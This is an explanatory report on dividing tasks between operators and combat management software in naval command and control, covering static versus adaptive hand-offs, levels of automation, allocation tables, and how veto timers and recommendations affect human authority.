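# Static and adaptive hand-offs between people and autonomy in command and control

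## Command-and-control workflows, hand-offs and triggers

Command and control is the military term for understanding a situation and directing people, equipment and information to change it. On a warship, much of this work happens in the command centre, where a team watches sensor displays, identifies nearby ships and aircraft, and decides how to respond. The team shares the work with software called the combat management system. Some tasks stay with a person, some stay with the software, and some move between them during the mission. A move in either direction is a hand-off, and the condition that starts it is its trigger. Designers can tie the trigger to the same outside event every time or to how the operator is coping. Much of the research on that choice comes from cockpits and air traffic control, where workload also changes from minute to minute.

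### The tasks on one track

The engagement workflow is the sequence of tasks from detecting a contact to deciding on a response, carrying it out and assessing the result. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, describes the naval version. It begins with correlation, which combines readings from different sensors over time into a track. A track is the combat management system's record of one object, including its position, path and other attributes, and whatever the crew has concluded about it so far.

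Classification determines what type of platform the track represents, such as a helicopter or a frigate. Identification determines whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. Threat assessment is a separate judgement of the danger the track poses to the ship or the units it protects, because a hostile track need not be a threat. For example, an enemy patrol aircraft on its way home may be neither able to attack nor about to do so. Engagement covers deciding to use some level of force and carrying out that decision.

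The team monitors each track throughout this sequence because the evidence for its identity can change. That evidence includes height, speed, manoeuvres, formation and whether the aircraft keeps to an air lane. If an apparent airliner leaves its lane and descends towards the ship, its track goes back to identification. A busy team has dozens of tracks at different points in the sequence.

De Greef and Arciszewski divide the work by object as well as by task. Identification, for example, is one small job repeated for every track, so an operator can identify some tracks while the software identifies the rest. In their scheme, a hand-off usually moves a few tracks to the software, and the operator goes on identifying the others.

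### How much of a task the machine does

A second way to divide the work is by how a person or computer processes information, rather than by naval task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed this division as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, list its four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation.

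Correlation mostly involves the first two stages and engagement the last two, but a single task can involve all four. Identifying an aircraft means collecting its flight path and any radio reply, weighing them, choosing a label and entering it. A designer can automate the collecting and weighing and leave the label to a person. The US Army's THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, has high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the fourth, where a human controls the execution of the action.

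"High" and "low" refer to the level of automation, a step on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. The best-known scale, from 1978, has ten levels. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a version in which the computer gives no help at level 1 and suggests a single option at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

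De Greef and Arciszewski use only four levels. Their software always builds its own view of every track, in parallel with the operator's. At ADVICE the operator can look that view up. At CONSENT the software also flags any disagreement between the two views, whereas most writers use "consent" for a machine that waits for permission to act. At VETO the software does the task and alerts the operator, who can intervene. At SYSTEM the software handles the task entirely.

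Military writing often reduces such scales to three phrases. A person is *in the loop* when the action waits for that person's decision, as at level 5. A person is *on the loop* when the machine will act unless the person steps in, as at level 6. A person is *out of the loop* when the machine acts and no one can intervene, as at level 10. These labels apply to a particular task at a given moment, so the same officer can be out of the loop for correlation and in the loop for engagement. Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for someone who is nominally supervising but has lost track of events, which can happen even to an operator who is on the loop and has a veto button.

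Such an operator has lost situation awareness. In the usual account, from the engineer Mica Endsley, situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Workload is the demand that tasks make on a person relative to that person's capacity at the time. Twenty tracks can be a light load for a well-trained operator who is rested and a very heavy one for the same operator at the end of a long watch. De Greef and Arciszewski note that too little work is also a hazard, because operators' attention slips and they lose situation awareness.

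### Who gives control and who takes it

Hand-offs differ in direction and in who starts them. Gao and colleagues combine these two differences into four kinds of hand-off, using terms largely from research on self-driving cars.

| Who starts it | Control goes to the machine | Control goes to the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Handover | Human override |
| The machine | AI override | Takeover |

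When an operator assigns all the helicopters to the software, that is a handover. When the operator takes a track back from the software, that is a human override. When the software cannot classify a contact and passes it to the operator, that is a takeover, even though the operator did not request it. When the software starts identifying tracks because the operator has fallen behind, that is an AI override.

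Gao and colleagues regard the AI override as a rare measure for cases where the human is performing very badly. It is much more prominent in research on command and control. A large part of the appeal of adaptive systems is that they can relieve an overloaded operator without first asking that operator to do one more thing, so the machine starts the transfer. Most such transfers also need a hand-back, in which the task returns to whoever held it before, once the reason for the hand-off has passed.

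A hand-off can move a task, authority over the task, or both. Authority is the right to decide, approve or stop. For example, software may compute a firing solution while an officer keeps the authority to fire. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, points out that once tasks can move during a mission, designers must also decide whether the human or the machine holds authority and responsibility after each move. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo hold that ultimate responsibility always rests with a human, so even when a machine gains authority over a task, a human is still responsible for the result.

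### From Fitts's lists to adaptive automation

The question of which tasks to give people and which to give machines is older than the computers that now make hand-offs easy. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report by Fitts and nine fellow psychologists for the US Air Navigation Development Board, listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were faster and more powerful, and were better at routine work, short-term storage, deductive reasoning and doing several things at once. The psychologists qualified the comparison because nobody could foresee what machines would later do.

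Lists of this kind lead naturally to a division of labour that designers settle once. Rauffet calls that approach static, and applies the term even to later, finer scales of automation if the designer picks one level and keeps it. Yet the psychologists in the 1951 report had already warned against assuming that people could watch over automatic machines and step in when they failed, and preferred to have machines monitor people. Someone who takes over in an emergency needs to have understood the traffic picture for some time beforehand, and long inactivity makes that harder.

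The American engineer William Rouse proposed a more flexible arrangement in the 1970s. His 1988 definition of adaptive aiding, which de Greef and Arciszewski quote, limits automation to moments when human performance needs support to meet operational requirements. The question then changes from "who does what" to "who does what under what conditions", in Rauffet's words. Rouse recalled that pilots' comments on the idea in 1974–75 ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", and that by 1987 they were positive but still conservative.

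The US Navy took up adaptive automation for fighter cockpits around 1990. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, set out the main methods but conceded that design guidance still rested largely on "armchair" analysis. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, collected early experiments and a taxonomy. The taxonomy separates automation that responds to events in the environment from automation that responds to real-time measurements of the human. It also covers transferring all or part of a function and changing the form of a task, such as from manual to voice control. Changing a task's form is not a hand-off, because the pilot remains responsible for the task.

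### What "static" and "adaptive" mean

Morrison's taxonomy classes both causes of change as "adaptive", which led to a good deal of later confusion. The cockpit researchers wanted an alternative to built-in automation that never changed, so anything that switched itself on and off looked adaptive by comparison.

Their simplest method was critical-event logic, in which a specified tactical event starts the automation. In an example from the 1992 report, the start of a "pop-up" weapon delivery could activate all of an aircraft's defensive measures. They class this as adaptive because the automation stays off unless the event occurs. The report also describes a simpler related system already in use, the US Navy's Aegis combat system. The ship's commander set a few rules for the current operational environment. In one mode, an enemy aircraft at a specified range made the system prepare a missile,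 and the operator pressed the fire button. In the fully automated mode, the defences operated without the operator. They consider such methods the "baseline" of adaptive automation, but criticise them for not responding to the operator's actual workload or performance.

Fifteen years later, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo used the same classification and made the same complaint. They also used "static" to mean two different things. The table lists five arrangements from their paper alongside the terms this report uses from here on.

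| Arrangement | Their word | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| A descent-planning aid for air traffic controllers, on all the time | Static | Fixed-owner |
| The same aid, on only when traffic density passes a threshold | Adaptive | Fixed-trigger |
| Automation that starts at a set point in the mission, where a model predicts poor performance | Static, or "model-based" | Fixed-trigger |
| Aircraft defences that start when a pop-up weapon delivery begins | Adaptive | Fixed-trigger |
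| Automatic target recognition that starts when the operator notices fewer than half of the changes on a map display | Adaptive | Adaptive |

Static allocation here means any allocation that is set before the mission and does not respond to how the operator is coping. It is fixed-owner if the same person or machine keeps the task throughout, and fixed-trigger if the task changes hands whenever one preset external condition holds, regardless of the team's state. A schedule is a fixed trigger whose condition is the time or the point reached in the mission. Allocation is adaptive only if the machine changes it during the mission in response to measured or estimated workload, performance or operator state. If the operator makes the change, the allocation is adaptable.

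The last row of the table is also a fixed rule, because the 50 per cent threshold never moves, and the same is true of most adaptive systems. It differs from a static rule in its input. A static rule uses a range or a traffic count, so two operators who face the same traffic get the same hand-off at the same moment. When the input is a score for how well the operator notices changes, one of them may get help while the other does not.

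Fixed and adaptive triggers are hardest to tell apart when outside conditions are used as a proxy for workload. Traffic density is a reasonable proxy for how hard a controller is working, so the researchers who called that threshold adaptive had some reason to. De Greef and Arciszewski also count tracks, but their method is adaptive because they use the number and character of the tracks to estimate the operator's load and combine that estimate with a model of the operator's performance. Comparing a bare count with a preset number is still a fixed trigger, because it means assuming that everyone tires at the same traffic level.

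### One track handled three ways

In this invented example, an unidentified aircraft appears 120 nautical miles from the ship and flies towards it at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. The task is to identify it, and the crew may be having a quiet watch or a busy one.

Under a fixed-owner allocation, the identification operator labels every track, even if the software already has a candidate label. On the quiet watch, the operator gets to this track in three minutes, with the aircraft still 96 miles away. On the busy watch, the track waits in a queue for thirteen minutes, and the aircraft is 16 miles away when the operator identifies it.

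A fixed trigger limits that delay. De Greef and Arciszewski describe an identification safety range, a distance by which every track should have an identity. If the range is 40 miles, the aircraft reaches it after ten minutes, and the software then labels any track that still lacks an identity. This helps on the busy watch, when the operator has not yet got to the track. On the quiet watch, the operator may have time to identify the track but be deliberately waiting for a reply to a radio call, and the software will still label it at 40 miles.

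With adaptive allocation, the software monitors the operator's load and performance. On the busy watch, its estimate passes the limit after two minutes, and it takes over the tracks the operator can give up with the least loss of situation awareness. This aircraft is one of them because it is flying steadily along an air lane, and the software identifies it at 104 miles. Seven minutes later, the queue has shrunk and the track goes back to the operator, who has to find out what happened to it in the meantime. On the quiet watch, the operator keeps the aircraft throughout, even while waiting for the radio reply.

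In that last case, a lightly loaded operator can still overlook a track, and a rule that looks only at overall load will not detect this. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore keep both triggers in one system. The load-based trigger deals with general overload, and the range trigger serves as a backup for a single missed track.

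## Listing the tasks and who can do them

In the example of the unidentified aircraft, the system could hand the track to the software only because a designer had already decided that both the operator and the software could identify it. Designers make such decisions in the first half of building a task allocation table. They break the workflow into tasks, choose the unit to allocate, rate what each person and machine can do alone or with help, and mark what each needs from the other. They set levels of automation and authority afterwards.

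### Breaking the workflow into tasks

Analysts usually list tasks using hierarchical task analysis, which splits a goal into tasks and the tasks into subtasks. The engagement workflow already supplies the top level, from correlation to engagement. A task needs more than one row if its parts require different abilities or permissions. For example, "Engage the track" covers choosing a weapon, computing a firing solution, approving the shot, launching and checking the result. Software may compute the firing solution better than anyone aboard, but the navy's rules forbid it to approve the shot, so these two subtasks need separate rows.

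Designers often have to list the tasks and who can do them for equipment that nobody has used yet. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020) studied the US Army's planned Next Generation Combat Vehicle. They had no vehicle to observe and no experienced crew to question, so they worked from military literature and interviews with two majors. To keep the job manageable, they limited it to half a platoon carrying out one kind of operation, an advance to make contact with the enemy. The half-platoon has seven people, who ride in one manned vehicle and control two robotic ones.

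They also listed who has to talk to whom, in four layers. The innermost layer covers the pair who drive and shoot for one robotic vehicle, and the outermost connects the platoon with its company and with other air and ground forces. An analyst who looked only at the innermost layer would miss much of a section leader's work.

The operator and the software also have to divide the work at the same points for a task to move between them. For example, the software might treat classification and identification as one calculation, while the operator does them separately. If the operator hands over only identification, the software may also overwrite the operator's classification.

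### A task, or a task on one track

"Identification" can mean identifying every contact or just one. Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft chose the smaller unit in their object-oriented work allocation. They start with the objects the crew deals with, mainly tracks, and attach tasks to each one. Each combination of track and task can then have its own owner in the table.

De Greef and Arciszewski report that dividing work by task alone had proved difficult because the crew repeats each task for every track. A list entry that assigns identification to the operator does not specify what happens to the twentieth track when the operator has time for only ten. They found the object-based division very easy to formalise and easy for naval users to understand.

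A designer can write a rule using fields in the combat management system's track records, such as "the software identifies every helicopter more than 60 miles away", and a programmer can implement it directly. The records have no comparable field for "half of identification". Handing a track to the software is also simple, because the system only has to start acting on the software's existing assessment of it. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (De Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) uses the equivalent unit for air traffic control, the individual flight.

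Tracks are not independent, however. Flying in formation is evidence of identity, so a rule that gives the software two aircraft from a formation of four splits that evidence between the software and a person. Other tasks, such as deciding which of two threats gets the last missile, don't belong to a single track. A practical table therefore needs a column showing whether each row covers one track, a group of tracks or the whole picture.

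### Rating each party alone and with help

Fitts's lists compared people and machines one ability at a time, and designers still work in much the same way. According to *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, most methods start from the strengths and weaknesses of individual humans or machines, then consider secondary factors such as cost, regulations and workers' safety. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024) criticises allocating tasks by strengths and weaknesses, but as a general rule it still assigns creativity, contextual judgement and ethics to people.

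This kind of comparison shows which party does each task better, but not what the other could have contributed. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) argues that joint work cannot be reduced to assigning separate tasks. It proposes interdependence analysis instead, a table for rating every party as both a performer and a helper.

The leftmost columns hold the task hierarchy. The next column lists the capacities that each subtask requires, including knowledge, skills and the ability to sense, decide or act. The remaining columns come in blocks, one for each way of staffing the task. Each block has a different performer in its first column and possible supporters in the others. The analyst gives each cell one of four colours, whose meaning depends on the column.

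| Colour | In a performer's column | In a supporter's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task alone | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Help could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it and needs help | Help is required |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

An orange performer beside an orange supporter marks a hard dependency, where the task fails without help. A green or yellow supporter marks a soft dependency, where help is optional but useful. A list of who is better at what cannot show soft dependencies. Johnson and colleagues believe, from their own observations, that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft dependencies.

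Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with an earlier robot, built by Fong, that could avoid obstacles by itself but could not reliably judge whether it could drive through one. A person could judge this better. For the designer to use that help, the person must be able to see the obstacle, the person's answer must change what the robot does, and the robot must predictably ask before going on. They call these requirements observability, directability and predictability. Fong met them with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

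Johnson and colleagues' team used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a demanding 2013 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The team came first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The result is encouraging, but the teams differed in much more than their method of analysis.

The colours led the team to different decisions for different parts of picking up a hose. With a network delay of at least half a second, the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team concentrated on making its walking reliable. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team did not automate that. The operator and the robot could each position the hand, but neither was fully reliable at it, and the team supported both methods. The team also let the operator control individual arm joints directly.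 This accounted for only 1 per cent of arm commands, but three runs would have failed without it.

*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) converts the colours into numbers, from 3 for green to 0 for red, and adds them up for each team member. The totals are convenient but can hide a task that the team member cannot do at all. For example, one green and one red add up to 3, as do one yellow and one orange, but only the first pair includes such a task. A designer who uses totals should therefore check the reds first.

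### Marking what each needs from the other

The colours show who can help, but one row can depend on another. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes three kinds of dependency from the coordination theory of Malone and Crowston. The output of one activity may be the input to another, as when identification needs a track from correlation. Two activities may share a resource, such as a radio channel. Two activities may also have to happen at related times, as when an operator warns an aircraft while a fighter pilot flies alongside to observe its reaction.

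*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) gives a formal test for the first kind. Let *a* be an action by one agent and *b* a later action by another. The two are interdependent if add(*a*) ⊆ pre(*b*), which means that every effect of *a* is a precondition of *b*. To count as constructive, the interdependence must also contribute to the goal and must not loop. A loop occurs when an object returns to an agent in the same state as before. For example, if the software passes an unclassified track to the operator and the operator sends it back unchanged, the two hand-offs form a loop and are not constructive.

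Designers can draw these links on the task list. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) colours the lowest-level tasks and connects them with arrows that show dependencies and information flow. Any dependency that is not green is a candidate for improvement.

### Which rows can change hands

A function can be reassigned only if another person or machine can perform it. In Rauffet's method, a function's allocation is static if it has a single resource, human or machine, and potentially dynamic if it has several separate resources. It is only potentially dynamic because a listed resource may be unavailable in a particular situation.

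Rauffet checks this by comparing each situation's minimum configuration with its potential. The minimum configuration is the set of functions that must be filled for the system to achieve its purpose, and the potential is the set of resources able to act in that situation. If the potential does not include the minimum configuration, there is a "design conflict" and no allocation will work.

Some such conflicts appear only when conditions combine. Suppose the software identifies aircraft from their transponder replies, and the operator identifies them by radioing the pilots. The operator can still do the job if the transponders fail, and the software can if the radio fails. If jamming disables both, neither can, and the designer has to add another means of identification or accept that some tracks will stay unidentified.

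When several allocations would work, the designer needs a criterion for choosing one. Rauffet gives the example of an electric bicycle. If the aim is to minimise the rider's workload, the motor runs, but the automatic monitoring of the bicycle's capacities is off to spare the rider the extra information. If the aim is to save energy, the machine can be off altogether.

Each agent must also be able to perform its whole set of functions, including coordinating with the others, according to *Requirements for effective function allocation*. For example, an operator may be able to take back any one of thirty tracks but not all thirty at once.

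A designer can therefore ask four questions about each row. Can at least two parties do the task? Will both be available in the situations where a hand-off is likely? Can the receiver manage it alongside its other tasks? Do both parties agree on what the task includes? If any answer is no, that row's allocation should be static, at least in that situation.

### Trade-offs between whole allocations

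Choosing the best performer for each task can still produce a poor overall allocation. The operator may be the best choice for each of identification, threat assessment and radio calls, but not have time to do all three. Roth, Sushereba and Militello (2019) therefore recommend comparing complete allocations. They found that most documented projects used a single method of allocation, and propose combining methods for four activities: analysing the demands of the work, exploring different ways of distributing it, examining how people and machines depend on each other in routine and unexpected conditions, and weighing the alternatives.

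In *A Strategy for Determining Optimal Crewing in Future Vertical Lift*, Ernst, Roth and colleagues (2019) adapted this approach to decide how to crew future military aircraft, with simulation as a way to evaluate the options.

This analysis takes effort. Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023), in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*, weighed that effort for F-35 fighters flying with drones against enemy air defences. Drawing on workshops with military officers, they compared coactive design with preset levels of automation, which require the designer to define roles and capabilities before the mission. They expected preset levels to work well in simple settings and coactive design to do better in complex ones.

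Their ratings for the F-35 case support only part of that. They rated coordination under preset levels as high against both simple and complex air defences, with the cost rising from medium against simple defences to high against complex ones. Under coactive design, they rated coordination as medium against both, and the cost fell from high to medium. Against complex defences, these preliminary ratings favour coactive design only on cost, since coordination is still rated higher under preset levels.

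### Three tasks worked through

In this invented example, a designer rates three tasks for one operator and one piece of software. The first colour in each cell is for the performer and the second is for the supporter.

| Task | Operator performs, software supports | Software performs, operator supports |
|---|---|---|
| Notice when a track leaves its air lane | Yellow, yellow | Green, red |
| Identify a track | Green, green | Yellow, yellow |
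| Warn an aircraft by radio and interpret the reply | Green, green | Orange, orange |

The software can watch the air lanes alone. Either a person or the software can identify a track, and each can help the other, so this task is a good candidate for hand-offs. The software can transmit a standard warning but cannot interpret an unexpected answer, so it cannot take over the whole radio task.

The designer also has to decide which automation to build first. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an "automation matrix", developed by Gacy in 2006, for ranking the tasks of soldiers who operate uninhabited vehicles. The matrix lists the soldiers' tasks and possible ways to automate them, then adds weights for factors such as the task's importance, its connectedness to other tasks and the expected workload. A simple algorithm combines the weights into a priority score for developing each automation.

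The simplest such algorithm is a weighted average. The designer scores each task from 1 to 5 on each factor, multiplies each score by the factor's weight, and adds the results. Of the two sets of weights below, the first gives the most weight to importance (0.5, with 0.3 for connectedness and 0.2 for workload) and the second to workload (0.6, with 0.2 for each of the other two factors).

| Automation | Importance | Connectedness | Expected workload | Priority, importance-led | Priority, workload-led |
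|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane alerts | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Identification | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Radio warnings | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Identification comes first and lane alerts last with the first weights, but lane alerts come first with the second, even though the scores are the same. With these scores, lane alerts overtake identification when workload carries more than half of the total weight. Identification stays ahead of radio warnings under any weights because it scores higher on all three factors. Trying several sets of weights helps show which parts of a ranking depend on them.

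Designers also have to judge whether each factor raises or lowers a task's priority. Here, high connectedness raises it because other tasks depend on the result. A designer could equally treat high connectedness as a reason for caution, since an error would spread to more tasks. The matrix also needs to be read alongside the capability ratings, because the importance-led ranking puts radio warnings second even though the software cannot complete that task.

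### Where the list goes wrong

The tasks easiest to overlook are those that exist only because people and software share the work. For example, if the software identifies a track while the operator talks to the pilot, someone has to enter the pilot's reply where the software can use it. An operator who did both jobs would remember the reply and not need to enter it.

Johnson and colleagues found a similar gap when they used a recorded script to automate grasping and lifting the hose. The robot could not verify its own grasp, and the script had removed the operator's chance to check it. After many failures, they let the operator step through the script and check each action. Any failure still meant aborting and writing a new script, so they also let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In the five competition runs of the hose task, 8 of the 50 scripts failed even with the operator intervening,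 and the team recovered from all 8.

Another common mistake is to rate capabilities only in good conditions. A rating describes one party with particular equipment at a particular time. Johnson and colleagues' operator could see the hose only after the team built a video display, so the team revised the table as the design changed. Ratings also change with conditions at sea. An operator rated green for identification on a quiet watch may be yellow on a busy one, and the software may be less reliable when aircraft behave unusually. Overload triggers fire on busy watches, so the designer should rate both parties for those conditions before deciding that a task can move.

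Designers may also mark a task as shareable when only one party can finish it. This is an easy mistake to make with the radio task in the example, because the software can do part of it. If an overload trigger hands the whole row to the software, the software sends the warning, but the operator still has to interpret the reply, possibly without having heard the warning. Splitting the row in two avoids this, because the software can then take over sending the warning while the operator always interprets the reply.

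## Writing authority and hand-offs into the table

Splitting the radio task leaves rows that someone can finish, but the table still records only capabilities. It shows that the software could identify a track, but not whether it may, when it should start, or what happens if the operator fails to notice. The second half of the designer's job is to settle these points for every row before the mission.

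### What each row has to settle

Nine entries cover most rows. The right-hand column fills them in for identifying one track on the invented ship from the earlier examples.

| Entry | What the designer decides | Example: identify one track |
|---|---|---|
| Performer | Who normally does the task | Identification operator |
| Supporter | Who helps | Software, which forms its own label |
| Authority | Who may decide, approve or stop | Identification operator, but only the warfare officer may confirm "hostile" |
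| Level of automation | The normal level and its limits | Normally CONSENT, never above VETO |
| Trigger | What starts a hand-off | Estimated workload passes a limit, or the track reaches 40 miles without an identity |
| Information passed | What the receiver needs in order to carry on | Evidence so far, current label, unanswered radio calls |
| Hand-back condition | When the task returns | Workload stays below a lower limit for two minutes |
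| Fallback | What happens if nobody responds | The track stays "unknown" and the warfare officer gets an alert |
| Lock | Whether the task must stay with a person | No, except for confirming "hostile" |

The performer of an action often differs from the holder of authority over it, and military doctrine gives a reason to list them separately. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine, which lists responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership as the five elements of command. Software can take over some of the decision-making for an action in the table, but there must still be a person who can stop the action and who will answer for the result. The authority entry should name one post, because if it names "the crew", two people who could both stop an action may each leave it to the other.

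The information entry matters most when a task changes hands partway through. Suppose the operator has just radioed a pilot when the software takes over the track. If the software receives only the flight path, it may treat the missing reply as suspicious after ten seconds. The operator also needs a summary when the track comes back, including any label the software changed and the evidence for the change.

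The hand-back condition needs a different limit from the trigger. If tracks leave the operator when a workload score rises above 80 and return when it falls below 80, they will switch back and forth whenever the score hovers around 80. Returning them only after the score has stayed below 60 for two minutes prevents most of this.

### Two pictures of every track

The designer needs a scale for the level entry that programmers can implement and officers can remember. The Dutch naval scheme, whose levels run from ADVICE to SYSTEM, bases its scale on how the combat management system stores data. De Greef and Arciszewski describe how the system keeps the operator's and the software's conclusions in separate data spaces, so the same track can be "neutral" in the operator's picture and "suspect" in the software's.

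The four levels differ in how the software's picture is used. At ADVICE, the operator can open it with a key press. At CONSENT, the operator can still do this and also gets a warning of discrepancies. At VETO and SYSTEM, the system acts on the picture. A hand-off therefore changes whether the operator's or the software's conclusion counts. The operator's last conclusion stays in the system, but it may be badly out of date by the time the track returns to the operator.

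VETO suits tasks such as labelling, where the alert shows the operator what the software is doing and the operator can change any label they disagree with. The alert is of little use for an action that nobody can reverse.

Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, add working agreements, which set a lower and an upper bound on automation. The end users choose both bounds in advance so that the machine cannot take on responsibility they never meant to give it. In a table, the rule for each row is:

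lowest permitted level ≤ current level ≤ highest permitted level

For airliners in an air lane, a crew might permit any level from CONSENT to SYSTEM. For an unknown aircraft flying towards the ship, it might permit only ADVICE and CONSENT. An adaptive trigger can then move the level only within those bounds. If the two bounds are equal, the level cannot change and the row is static. The lower bound guarantees a minimum of help, so an operator whose row starts at CONSENT will always get a warning when the pictures differ.

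Working agreements are a plausible way to make adaptive automation acceptable to a crew, but little experience at sea supported them. When Arciszewski and colleagues proposed these agreements, they found no examples of adaptive automation in real operational settings.

### What a wrong recommendation does

For rows that contain a decision, the designer must choose how far the software should go towards making it. Rovira and colleagues (2007) studied this choice with simulated engagement decisions. According to *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, participants had a map of enemy and friendly units, a task window and a communications module. They had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to fight it.

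Rovira and colleagues compared four aids. The first listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with information such as the distance between them, and left the judgement to the participant. The other three made recommendations: a ranking of every pairing, the best three pairings, or the single best one. The recommendations were correct either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

Correct recommendations made participants' decisions faster and more accurate, and the single best choice improved accuracy most. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the plain list. It fell further at 80 per cent reliability than at 60, probably because people check an aid less when it is usually right. Crocoll and Coury found a similar pattern in a 1990 air-defence task, where imperfect advice did more harm as a recommendation than as information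 about the target.

Average accuracy can hide this damage. If an aid is right with probability *r*, the team's overall accuracy is

*A* = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

where *a* is the team's accuracy when the aid is right and *b* its accuracy when the aid is wrong. Take some invented figures: a plain list gives 85 per cent accuracy throughout, while a recommendation gives 95 per cent when it is right and 55 per cent when it is wrong. At 80 per cent reliability, the recommendation wins narrowly, with 87 per cent. At 60 per cent, it loses, with 79 per cent. The two aids break even at 75 per cent.

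If the software is 80 per cent reliable, the team makes 13 errors in 100 decisions with the recommendation and 15 with the list. But 9 of the 13 occur when the software is wrong, compared with 3 of the 15. If the software misjudges an unusual type of aircraft, it may make the same mistake whenever that type appears, and the team will often follow it.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that decision automation should stay moderate in high-risk work, with a person making the final decision. The experiment supports a stricter rule. Participants made the final choice with every aid, so human authority alone didn't prevent the damage. A lower level of decision automation didn't prevent it either, since even ranking all the options caused it.

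In a decision row, the software should normally gather and display the evidence but show its ranking only after the person has entered a view. The CONSENT level is similar for identification, where the operator chooses a label and the system then flags any disagreement. Rovira and colleagues did not test having the person answer first, so the benefit of doing so is inferred from their results. This order also takes longer, and a designer may prefer an immediate recommendation where seconds matter and the software is very reliable.

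### Different levels for different stages

A single level for the whole workflow would be too high for some rows or too low for others. Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, reached this view in *Designing by Degree* while designing controls for uncrewed boats that sail with a naval fleet. They started from an eight-level NASA scale that divides work into observing, orienting (interpreting what one observes), deciding and acting. They named each level and stated whether it places the person in, on or out of the loop.

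| Level | Name | The person's part | Loop status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Does everything without automation | Is the loop |
| 2 | Operated | Does every step, with automation as a tool | In |
| 3 | Informed | Creates and assigns tasks, then supervises closely | In |
| 4 | Task delegation | Selects from tasks that the automation proposes | In |
| 5 | Play delegation | Sets goals and limits, and can veto a preset plan before it starts | On |
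| 6 | Goal delegation | Sets goals and can intervene once execution has begun | On |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | Sets the mission, hears about it when necessary and can override after the start | On |
| 8 | Mission delegation | Sets the mission and has no further contact | Out |

The team first built one interface for level 4 and one for level 6. Two naval operations experts tried both in a three-step scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better throughout, so they designed a mixed-level pattern, which two more experts evaluated.

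In the mixed pattern, the automation gathers and interprets information at level 6, and the operator can open the unfiltered data. It ranks possible actions at level 4 and explains its reasoning, and the operator can add other actions. The level for carrying out an action depends on the type of action. Routine manoeuvres, such as keeping boats apart, go ahead automatically, but safety-critical or escalatory actions require human approval.

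The experts preferred different levels for different stages, which is a good reason to give each row its own level. But these are four people's opinions of interfaces, and van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated the pattern's claimed advantages. They also list mode confusion and over-reliance among its risks. The ranked actions need particular care, because Rovira and colleagues found that wrong advice did harm in the same kind of arrangement.

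Van Tuijn and colleagues call their approach adaptive automation, but the pattern they specify is static allocation, or adaptable allocation if the operator switches modes during the mission. The level of automation depends on the type of action and on settings that the crew can choose before the mission, and nothing measures the operator's workload.

### When silence counts as consent

The mixed pattern has a more serious problem in its "human-approved" mode. In the overall description, the system carries out escalatory actions only after a person approves them, but in the detailed design it also does so when a visible veto timer runs out. An officer's inaction therefore counts as approval, even if the officer is busy, has left the console or has lost the data link.

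Crews can lock critical tasks to the human-approved mode before the mission, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the lock prevents a switch to the autonomous mode and the timer is part of the human-approved mode. Level 4 has the same rule, even though the framework places the person in the loop at that level. On the ten-level scale from 1978, a limited time to veto is level 6, one step above the level that waits for approval.

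Designers should therefore use two different entries, such as "requires an explicit yes" and "goes ahead after 30 seconds unless stopped". The second can be the right choice. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of a fighter when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot may be unconscious, and an unnecessary climb usually does far less harm than a crash. The system has saved several lives. The National Academies class it as adaptive, but its trigger is fixed because it responds to the terrain and the flight path.

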